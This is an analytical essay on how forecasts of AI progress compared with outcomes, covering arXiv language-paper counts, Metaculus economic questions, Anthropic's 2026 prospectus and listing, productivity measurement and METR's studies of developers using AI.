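*Authors and titles for cs.CL in Oct 2020* (2020) and *Authors and titles for cs.CL in Sep 2021* (2021) show that the autumn burst of papers in cs.CL, arXiv's code for computation and language, mostly moved from October to September. September's count nearly doubled from 2020 to 2021 and October's fell sharply, but the total for the two months rose by 7%. The year ending 30 September 2021 included both bursts and had about 8,550 papers, while the year ending a month later included only the second and had about 8,150.

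The rises in January and June may also reflect changes in the conference calendar. January 2021 included newly accepted EACL papers, while 2020 had no EACL. ACL announced its decisions in April 2020 but in May 2021, so more of its papers appeared in June 2021. A forecaster can limit such errors by choosing periods that start and end in weeks with little conference activity, or by checking the new conference calendar before applying last year's pattern.

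### Was the tournament's half-year a quiet one?

For computer science as a whole, January to June contained 47.5% of the papers in 2020, 49.1% in 2022 and 48.6% in 2025. A growing field has fewer papers in the first half of a year even without seasons. If it grows at a rate g, the expected share is

1 / (1 + √(1 + g)),

which is 47.2% for growth of 25% and 49.2% for growth of 7%. Those are roughly the growth rates around 2020 and 2022, so growth explains nearly all of the difference between the halves. The tournament's periods ran from mid-December to mid-June, which replaces half of June with half of December. December is the lighter month, but this removes only about 1% of the papers.

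Language research is a better test because its papers arrive in stronger bursts. Based on the one-year total, about 4,120 language papers appeared from mid-June to mid-December 2021, 5% more than the 3,938 in the previous half-year. If the field grew by 5% a year, growth would account for about half of that increase, leaving a seasonal effect of about 2%. By comparison, the crowd's median forecast for the six-month question was 12% too high.

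The half-year's count was not low, because it included two large bursts of papers, in April and June. Prieto's concern is plainly right for counts over a month or two, but it is much weaker for six months. One year can't establish a seasonal pattern, though, and this test doesn't cover subjects such as computer vision, whose papers follow other conferences.

Forecasts of paper counts can be accurate despite seasonal swings. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) reports that a crowd's mean forecast for the number of AI papers from July to September 2020 was 10,793, and 10,808 appeared. Deadlines should affect a three-month count more than a six-month one. This is only one question, though, and the forecast's accuracy may be partly luck.

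### The twelve-month question

The one-year forecasts were mostly worse than the six-month ones. If deadlines had caused the errors, the one-year forecasts should have been better, because a year contains a full round of conferences. On the one-year language question, the median forecast of Metaculus users was 19% too high, a bigger error than on any six-month question. In five of the six subjects that had both kinds of question, all but AI safety, the median exceeded the result by more on the one-year question than on the six-month one.

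A moved deadline probably doesn't explain the error. The counting period began and ended in January, when about 15 language papers appeared a day. Even if two weeks of papers had fallen outside the period, the total would have changed by about 210, while the crowd's forecast was off by 1,515.

Both errors fit a single wrong assumption about growth. From mid-June to mid-December 2020 there were about 3,860 language papers, if July 2020, the one month missing from these figures, had about 450, as July 2021 did. The growth that a later count implies is

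yearly growth = (later monthly rate / earlier monthly rate)^(12/m) − 1,

where m is the number of months between the midpoints of the two periods.

| Period forecast | m | Growth in the median forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months from mid-December 2020 | 6 | 29% | 4% |
| Twelve months from mid-January 2021 | 10 | 30% | 5% |

If the guess for July 2020 is off by 100 papers, these rates all shift in the same direction by up to seven points, so the gap between forecast and actual growth would remain. The crowd expected about the same growth on both questions, but the error had more time to build up on the longer one.

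### Slower growth in 2021

Growth also slowed in the rest of computer science, though less sharply. January and February 2020 together had 27% more papers than the same months of 2019 (*Article statistics for 2019*, 2019). The year-on-year increase was 12% in February 2021 (17% per day, since February 2020 had an extra day), 14% in May and 19% in September. Growth was weaker still in 2022. *Article statistics for 2022* (2022) shows 5% more papers in February than a year earlier, 13% more in May and almost no increase in September.

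The total number of computer-science papers rose by 15% between 2020 and 2022, or 7% a year. From 2022 to 2025 it rose by 23% a year. A forecast of 25% to 30% annual growth would have been roughly right before the tournament and close afterwards, but far too high for the two years in which the tournament's publication questions resolved. The counts alone don't show why growth slowed. One speculative explanation is that the pandemic inflated the 2020 count, for instance because researchers confined to their homes finished papers sooner.

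Deadlines may have contributed indirectly to the crowd's misses by making the slowdown hard to see in the monthly figures. Forecasting on the two language questions closed in February and March 2021. Figures available by then showed 603 language papers in November 2020, down from 623 in November 2019, after a rise of 46% the year before. But the count for January 2021 was 63% higher than for January 2020. A forecaster would have expected no growth from the November figures but rapid growth from the January ones.

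Slower growth also weakens the strongest part of Prieto's split. If a slowdown lowered the counts in every subject, the crowd mostly repeated one error about one unusual period. That gives little reason to expect forecasts of paper counts to be too high in general.

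## Revenue, market value, productivity and GDP

Prieto found that the Metaculus tournament's economic forecasts were slightly too high, but not by enough to show bias. Later forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low by almost half. These results are compatible because none of the tournament's resolved questions covered what customers paid for AI, and different economic indicators respond to AI at very different times.

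### Four economic measures

Market value is the price of a company's shares multiplied by their number. It depends on the profits investors expect over the company's whole future, which they discount because later money is worth less to them. If next year's profit is π, profit grows at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return r, then

value = π / (r − g).

Suppose investors expect a profit of $50 billion next year and growth of 5% a year after that. If they require a return of 8%, the company is worth about $1,670 billion. If interest rates rise and they require 9%, it is worth $1,250 billion, a quarter less, although its technology and customers haven't changed.

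Revenue reflects usefulness more closely than market value does because it is what customers pay now, but it mixes price with quantity. A company that halves its price and sells twice as much earns the same revenue as before. Some customers also pay for trials they later abandon.

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, so a firm that drafts one letter a week with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents.

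Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and GDP is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces. Final goods and services exclude whatever firms use up in making something else, so revenue from AI doesn't automatically add to GDP. When a bank spends $1 million on an AI service as a running cost, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the bank's falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the bank then produces more, or if staff use the time saved to produce something elsewhere.

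### The tournament's questions

The table lists all ten resolved economic questions, using data Prieto released with his analysis. IGM is a fund that holds American technology shares.

| Quantity | Date | Median forecast | Result | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and information services' share of US GDP | Early 2021 | 3.04% | 3.09% | 64 |
| | Third quarter of 2021 | 3.17% | 3.22% | 61 |
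| | Third quarter of 2022 | 3.29% | 3.13% | 19 |
| Weight of information technology and communications in the S&P 500 | June 2021 | 39.20% | 39.16% | 49 |
| | January 2022 | 39.17% | 38.35% | 35 |
| Price of IGM | June 2021 | $387 | $393 | 59 |
| Price of IGM, in 2019 dollars | February 2023 | $461 | $281 | 4 |
| Alphabet's market value | February 2023 | $1.84 trillion | $1.05 trillion | 1 |
| Index of US semiconductor production | April 2021 | 199.8 | 198.8 | 35 |
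| Change in automation of key US professions | January 2022 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 45 |

Six of the ten median forecasts came within about 2% of the result. The forecasts for the two share prices in February 2023 were 64% and 75% too high. Without those two questions, the average outcome percentile rises from 37 to 46, so they account for most of the apparent bias in this category, and the same fall in technology shares decided both.

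That fall explains only part of the error. Alphabet was worth about $1.5 trillion when forecasting closed in April 2021, and the median forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, which Prieto thought surprisingly bullish. If Alphabet had kept its April 2021 value, the forecast would still have been more than 20% too high. The decline below that value accounts for roughly $450 billion of the $790 billion miss.

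The optimism still looked justified in January 2022, when Alphabet's market value was $1.9 trillion, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which tech company will be the first to reach a market cap* (2022). The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to about 4.6% in February 2023, and technology shares fell steeply, consistent with the formula above.

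Inflation added to the miss. Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be at market close on 2023-02-14?* (2021) records a result of $1.05 trillion, but Alphabet's share price that day implied about $1.2 trillion. Consumer prices had risen by about 18% since 2019, which almost exactly accounts for the difference, so Metaculus probably expressed the result in 2019 dollars, as it did explicitly in *What will the price of IGM be, on 2023-02-14, in 2019 USD?* (2021). In 2019 dollars, Alphabet's January 2022 value of $1.9 trillion becomes about $1.73 trillion, or roughly the 40th percentile of the forecast, so the same forecast would have looked almost unbiased if it had been due thirteen months earlier.

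The forecast for the IGM fund was wrong in the same way. The crowd expected the fund to gain about 25% by February 2023 from its June 2021 price of about $370 in 2019 dollars, but it lost about 24%.

A company's value can also fall because AI is improving elsewhere. In early February 2023, days before the Alphabet question came due, the company lost about $100 billion of market value after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Investors were already worried that ChatGPT would take users from Google's search engine. Someone who foresaw the chatbots of 2022 could have predicted a lower value for Alphabet, so a low outcome on this question doesn't clearly mean slow AI progress.

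Industry weights in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, always add up to 100%, so technology's weight can rise because oil companies did badly. Weights also change when companies are reclassified. In March 2023, the firms that maintain the industry classification moved Visa and Mastercard from information technology to financials, which took a couple of percentage points off technology's weight without affecting any company's business.

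Still, AI has visibly affected the index since the last of these questions resolved. Chipmakers' weight rose from 5.05% in 2022 to 16.67% in April 2026, according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Semis Take Over Tech* (2026). In early 2021, the 33 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the combined sector weighting of Information Technology and Communications be* (2021) expected technology and communications to reach 47.1% by January 2030, about nine points above the January 2022 level. Chipmakers alone gained more than nine points, though other technology companies' weight may have fallen in the meantime.

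The tournament's longest economic questions will be better evidence on AI than the early ones. The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will Alphabet Inc.'s market capitalisation be at market close on 2026-12-14* (2020) is $3.02 trillion in 2020 dollars, or nearly $4 trillion in today's dollars. Alphabet first passed $4 trillion in January 2026, so the result could easily fall above or below the median. However, forecasting stayed open until February 2025, when the crowd had already seen two years of the AI boom.

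*What percent will software and information services contribute to US GDP*, a Metaculus question, has an estimate of 6.13% for the end of 2030, almost double the 3.13% of late 2022. The industry's share would have to grow by about 8.5% a year to reach that, but it hardly changed during 2021 and 2022. AI may have mattered a great deal even if the forecast is wrong, because gains in hospitals or factories don't count toward the software industry's share.

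### Revenue in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close, also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI called this the most striking result of the survey.

The survey's outdated revenue figure explains at most part of why respondents' forecasts were too low. The survey told them that the three companies' revenue stood at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, far below $30.4 billion.

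A more generous version of the check supposes that respondents would have kept the growth factor implied by their median:

6.4 × (16 / 4.7) = $21.8 billion.

By these two calculations, the old baseline explains $3.2 billion to $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 22% to 40%. Most of the error remains because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, far more than respondents had expected.

Another possible excuse is that people forecast the year's total revenue instead of the annualized figure. The difference is large when revenue grows this fast. If it rose smoothly from an annual rate of $6.4 billion to one of $30.4 billion, the total for the year would be

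(30.4 − 6.4) / ln(30.4 / 6.4) = $15.4 billion.

Someone who misread the question in this way and forecast $16 billion would therefore have predicted the actual total almost exactly. Epoch AI doubted that many respondents had misread it. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify, so misreading could have contributed more than those counts suggest. But the survey gave the baseline as an annualized figure, and anyone who multiplied it by a growth factor got an annualized forecast, whether or not they noticed the distinction.

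*AI 2027* predicted revenue more accurately than market value, according to AI Futures Project. It predicted that the leading AI company would have $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Its prediction for market value was too optimistic. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did not reach that value until October.

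By contrast, the survey's respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.625%, up from around 0.4% in 2024. A handful of respondents predicted more than 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market.

This miss is less informative than the one on revenue. In a poll of 1,000 people, 2% is 20 people and 0.625% is about six, and Epoch AI suspected that many respondents had picked a small round number. AI also competes with inflation, immigration and other issues in the news, so people can worry about it a good deal without ranking it first. Forecasters have not become more cautious since, though. A copy of the related Metaculus question on January 2028 shows a median of 18%, with the middle half of the probability between 9%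 and 35%.

### Anthropic's accounts and its share price

Until late 2026, revenue figures for the leading AI companies came mostly from leaks and the companies' own announcements. That changed on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. American law makes a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
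| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure, and subtracting it from the half-year total gives the first. The third-quarter figure comes from an amended filing described in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though both rates are unusually high for a company of this size.

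Multiplying the third quarter by four gives annualized revenue of about $68 billion. If revenue grew evenly at 47% a quarter, September's was about $6.4 billion, and multiplying that month by 12 gives $77 billion. Two accurate reports of the same company's annualized revenue can therefore differ by 13%. The first version of the prospectus left the run-rate figure blank.

OpenAI's revenue is much less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects OpenAI to list its shares too, in 2027, so outsiders may have to wait until then for comparable accounts.

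Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to how its business is doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that came from accounting for notes and similar agreements that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Anthropic's operations made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

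Anthropic's market value was far less steady than its revenue. In October, some investors cut their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Anthropic had just disclosed some of its finances, and AI shares were falling worldwide as investors began to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off soon. In November, the company sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might have to issue.

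Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they closed at just over $97, which works out at about $1.75 trillion. A forecast of $2 trillion for that day would have been right at the open and about 14% too high at the close, although Anthropic's models had not changed.

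*AI 2027* has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a market value of $2.5 trillion by 2026. Anthropic passed the revenue mark by the third quarter but ended its first trading day at about 70% of the scenario's $2.5 trillion. Investors seem to have paid less for each dollar of AI revenue than the scenario assumed. They had reason to, because Anthropic warned that its growth might not last and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, or 13 times its annualized revenue, nearly all for computing.

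### Who uses AI, and who profits from it

Adoption is growing far more slowly than revenue. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

That is a quarter of the 88% that Stanford HAI's index gives for organizations, mainly because the surveys reach different kinds of firm. The Census Bureau includes very small businesses and counts each firm once. If an economy has one company of 10,000 people and nine shops of five people each, and only the large company uses AI, adoption is 10% of firms, but that company employs more than 99% of workers. An earlier version of the Census question also gave much lower figures than the current one because its wording covered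 only AI used in producing goods or services, while the current version covers any business function.

Revenue can grow quickly even when adoption is slow, because existing customers can spend more. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, according to Kahawatungu. The number of customers that paid at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900. Anthropic probably took some of this spending from competitors, so its growth overstates the growth of the whole market. But nearly all of this growth would be absent from a count of adopters, since a firm that goes from a few trial accounts to a multimillion-dollar contract was already using AI.

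The effect on customers' own profits is harder to find. McKinsey (2026) reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

The share can stay flat while AI's effects grow, because a company whose gain went from 0.1% to 5% of profit counts once in both years. The share may also be too low or too high, since executives are estimating what profits would have been without AI. Competition can also hide productivity gains. An insurer that cuts its costs by 10% makes more profit, but if every insurer does the same, they may end up lowering their prices, which passes the benefit to customers and returns profits to roughly where they were. So McKinsey's result is decent evidence that most companies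 are not yet making noticeably more money from AI, but weak evidence that AI has failed to make them more productive.

### Why productivity can lag

Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. The gain to the whole economy is roughly

share of firms using AI × share of their work affected × saving on that work.

If 22% of firms use AI for a fifth of their work and save 25% on that work, the overall saving is 1.1%. Spread over four years, that is less than 0.3% a year, which is hard to detect in a statistic that regularly moves by more than a percentage point from one quarter to the next. Giving large firms more weight would raise the estimate, perhaps several-fold, but it would still be small compared with a 13-fold rise in one company's revenue.

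Measured productivity can fall at first when firms adopt a technology with many uses. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that these firms have to retrain staff, reorganize work and clean up their data. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but statisticians count the hours spent on it and mostly leave the resulting asset out of national accounts.

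A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of output a year. For years 1 and 2, it moves ten of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. They return to production in year 3. The new methods raise output per production worker above its starting level by 5% in year 2 and 10% in year 3.

| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
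|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.5 | 10.5 | 105 | +5% | +5% |
| 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | +16% | +5% |

The investment column values the ten workers' time at what they would otherwise have produced. Since the number of workers never changes, output and productivity grow at the same rate. Measured productivity falls and then rises sharply above its starting point, tracing a J-shaped curve, although the firm actually improved at a steady pace after the first year.

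The later boom is as misleading as the early slump. The firm's new methods are an asset that helps to produce its output, but nobody counted the asset, so the official figures credit its whole contribution to a sudden rise in efficiency. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their method to American investment in computer hardware and software. Adding the unmeasured assets that went with it raised the level of productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9% over the official figure. (They used total factor productivity, which compares output with capital as well as labour.)

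The J-curve is a weak explanation for AI's effect on productivity because failed projects also lower measured productivity at first. A firm that wastes ten workers on a useless project also reports 90 units in year 1. Disappointing productivity is therefore evidence of hidden investment only if something else, such as spending on training or consultants, shows that firms are investing. Computers are an encouraging precedent, but American productivity growth did not pick up from about 1.5% a year to about 3% until the mid-1990s, decades after firms began buying them.

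GDP also misses benefits that nobody pays for. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion of value a year from generative AI, equal to about 0.6% of US GDP. Most of that value would not appear in GDP even if the tools cost money, because GDP counts what people pay, not how much more they would have been willing to pay.

A related problem is that a useful invention can at first lower measured output by making a service cheaper. Suppose a company once paid a translator $1,000 for a manual and now pays $10 for an AI translation of the same quality. If statisticians treat the two as the same service at a lower price, output adjusted for inflation is unchanged. If they treat the AI translation as a new product, measured output falls by $990, although the company has the same manual. Output may rise over time as the translator does other work.

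### Why GDP can rise early

A company's spending on data center buildings, power equipment and chips counts toward GDP as investment as soon as it happens, even if the finished data center never does anything useful. Investors' hopes for AI can therefore raise GDP years before AI affects other industries.

Imports limit how much data center spending adds to GDP, because GDP measures domestic production and statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers, investment rises by $10 billion, net exports fall by $6 billion, and GDP rises by $4 billion.

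Economists have disagreed widely about how much AI investment has added to GDP growth. In September 2025, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of that year, and that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, later judged that AI investment had added almost nothing to growth in 2025, largely because much of the equipment was imported.

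Furman's figure counts investment before subtracting imports, so the two claims are less contradictory than they sound. Hatzius' approach is better for estimating how much AI added to domestic production. Furman also warned that his figure did not mean the economy would have stalled without the AI boom, since lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Both calculations concern the cost of building the machines that run AI systems, not what those systems can do.

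### How much of US productivity growth is due to AI

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the rising part of the curve had begun. In the *Financial Times* article *The AI productivity take-off is finally visible*, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Revised data showed that employers had added far fewer jobs in 2025 than the government first thought, while output had held up, which implied higher productivity.

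His estimate relied partly on an early projection that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The first official figure, published days later, was 1.4%. One weaker quarter only slightly lowers growth for the whole year, but it weakens the case for a take-off at the end of the year. The quarterly productivity figures are also erratic, going from a decline in the first quarter of 2025 to growth at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third.

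Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, wrote in the same month that he could not see AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) supports him for the period up to then. It surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 80% reported that AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is under half a percent a year.

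The lowest prominent estimate of AI's long-run effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The paper multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably affect within ten years, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, which gives a gain in total factor productivity of no more than 0.66% over the decade. If this estimate is right, AI can explain very little of a year in which productivity grew more than a percentage point faster than usual.

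Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his answer depends almost entirely on the 5%. He based that share on studies of which tasks the AI of 2023 could help with and how many would be worth automating. Models can now do much longer tasks, so the share is probably too low, though nobody has established by how much. If AI profitably affected 20% of tasks and saved the same 14%, the gain would be 2.8% over ten years. That would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the United States but would add less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

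AI could therefore explain all of the acceleration to Brynjolfsson's 2.7% only under the most optimistic assumptions about how widely firms used it in 2025. Other possible causes include heavy investment in equipment and slower hiring after several years of taking on many inexperienced workers. National figures can't separate these effects from AI's. Faster productivity growth in the industries and firms that use AI most would be better evidence of AI's effect, provided their productivity wasn't already growing faster before they adopted it.

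## Whether the split shows that AI is more capable than useful

The split in the Metaculus forecasts could mean that AI became more capable without becoming equally useful. Prieto went only as far as calling the result consistent with that picture. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated compute, publication counts and, slightly, economic figures.
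2. All these forecasts rested on one shared expectation of how fast AI would progress.
3. Benchmark scores track what AI systems can do.
4. The other indicators track the attention AI receives and its effect on the real world.

If all four assumptions hold, capability grew faster than forecasters expected of AI in general and impact grew more slowly than they expected, so capability grew faster than impact. The forecast errors did happen, although many of them came from short-term questions and one slow period for preprints. The assumption of a shared expectation is easier to overlook because it is about the forecasters rather than AI.

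### Two worlds with the same forecast errors

Suppose progress is measured in months, with a normal year bringing 12 months of new capability and 12 months of new use. In one world, forecasters expect a normal year for both, but capability advances by 15 months and use by only 9. In another, both advance by 12 months, but forecasters expected only 9 for capability, because they were hesitant to predict record test scores, and 15 for use, because they assumed that a recent boom would continue.

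| World | Quantity | Expected | Actual | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | Capability | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Real gap | Use | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Timid forecasters | Capability | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| Timid forecasters | Use | 15 | 12 | −3 |

A tournament reveals only the last column, which is the same in both worlds. In general,

miss on capability − miss on use = (actual capability − actual use) − (expected capability − expected use).

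The left side of the equation is 6 in both scenarios, but it equals the real gap between capability and use only if forecasters expected the two to progress equally.

Metaculus forecasters probably looked at each question separately and extended whatever they had last seen. They expected the number of language papers to grow by almost 30% a year but several benchmark records to hardly move. Someone could hold both views consistently, for instance by expecting a lot of unproductive research, but that explanation is less likely.

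Some forecasters also deliberately separate benchmark progress from progress toward human-level AI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland at one point expected human-level AI around 2031, whereas Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI, so Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly without shortening his timeline. Forecasts from a group that included both men would therefore combine different views of what benchmark scores mean.

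The four-premise argument leads to the opposite conclusion when applied to the AI Digest survey for 2025. Respondents forecast most benchmarks about right and revenue far too low, which would mean that usefulness had advanced faster than capability. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation, that respondents had less good data on AI's real-world effects to extrapolate from.

A better-designed contest could distinguish the two possibilities by having forecasters predict how much revenue AI companies will earn if the best score on some test reaches 80%. If the score reached 80% and revenue fell below the forecasts, timidity about scores couldn't explain the shortfall. Individual forecasts would also help, because a shared expectation implies that people who predict high scores also predict heavy use. So would comparing the crowd's forecasts with simple trend lines. If a trend line predicted the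 scores well and the crowd did not, the crowd was too timid. Prieto's suspicion that several of the surprising records fit the longer trend is slight evidence of timidity.

### What the indicators track

Benchmark scores track capability only roughly, because leaked answers, faulty problems and changes of harness distort them. The tests also mostly cover tidy tasks, and a high score shows that a model is good at tasks like those. Epoch AI points out that the problems in RE-Bench, a machine-learning test, give a model clear feedback and rarely require it to handle several tasks at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

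The premise that the other indicators track attention and impact is much weaker. The compute questions were about supercomputers, gaming cards and training compute, none of which measures attention to AI or its impact. Paper counts reflect attention, but only that of researchers. Share prices and stock-index weights often move for reasons unrelated to AI.

Of the 37 resolved questions outside the benchmark category, only one was about the automation of work. Three more were about the software industry's share of GDP, which includes much besides AI products. The average outcome percentile of these four was 47. Four questions are too few to establish that forecasts of impact were unbiased, but they don't support the idea that impact fell short of forecasts.

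The tournament is therefore poor evidence about the gap between capability and usefulness. Studies that directly compare test results with useful work are much better evidence, and most of them are about programming.

### Programmers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects on which they had worked for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

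change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Unlike most of the Metaculus proxies, these were forecasts of usefulness itself, and they were much too high.

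Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and the developers knew them so well that a model had little to add. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both factors contributed to the slowdown, and thought AI might well speed up work on small, new projects. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which completion times don't measure.

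Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If a developer has one task like that and ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. But if the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures no saving.

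The new trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which made it easier to turn down, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. Still, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the data suggest recent models speed developers up materially. The slowdown of early 2025 no longer describes AI's effect on programmers well, but the new trial does not give a reliable replacement figure.

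### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a problem as solved when the model's code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to accept the change. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure, so a 34% approval rate counts as 50%.

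Even with this allowance, the models' approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the automated tests, which underrates the models if the tests reject valid solutions. When it had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 problems, they found a valid solution to only one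 of the problems, so the error was probably small in these three projects.

Usefulness can be lower than a test score without falling further behind it proportionally. METR found that approval rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR included only the leading models. A difference of about this size would also appear if approval stayed at a constant proportion of the test score. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests 56% of the time on average, so their adjusted approval rate was about 57% of their test score. Test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year. If approval had stayed at 57% of the score, it would have risen by 16 points a year, or 12 points less than the score. The actual difference of 9.6 points was slightly smaller, so in this sample the approval rate grew about as fast, proportionally,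 as the test score.

### What happened at one company

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each of them got accepted. The company did not limit their use of AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

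By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is less certain than it sounds because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods designed for cases where people start at different times gave average increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

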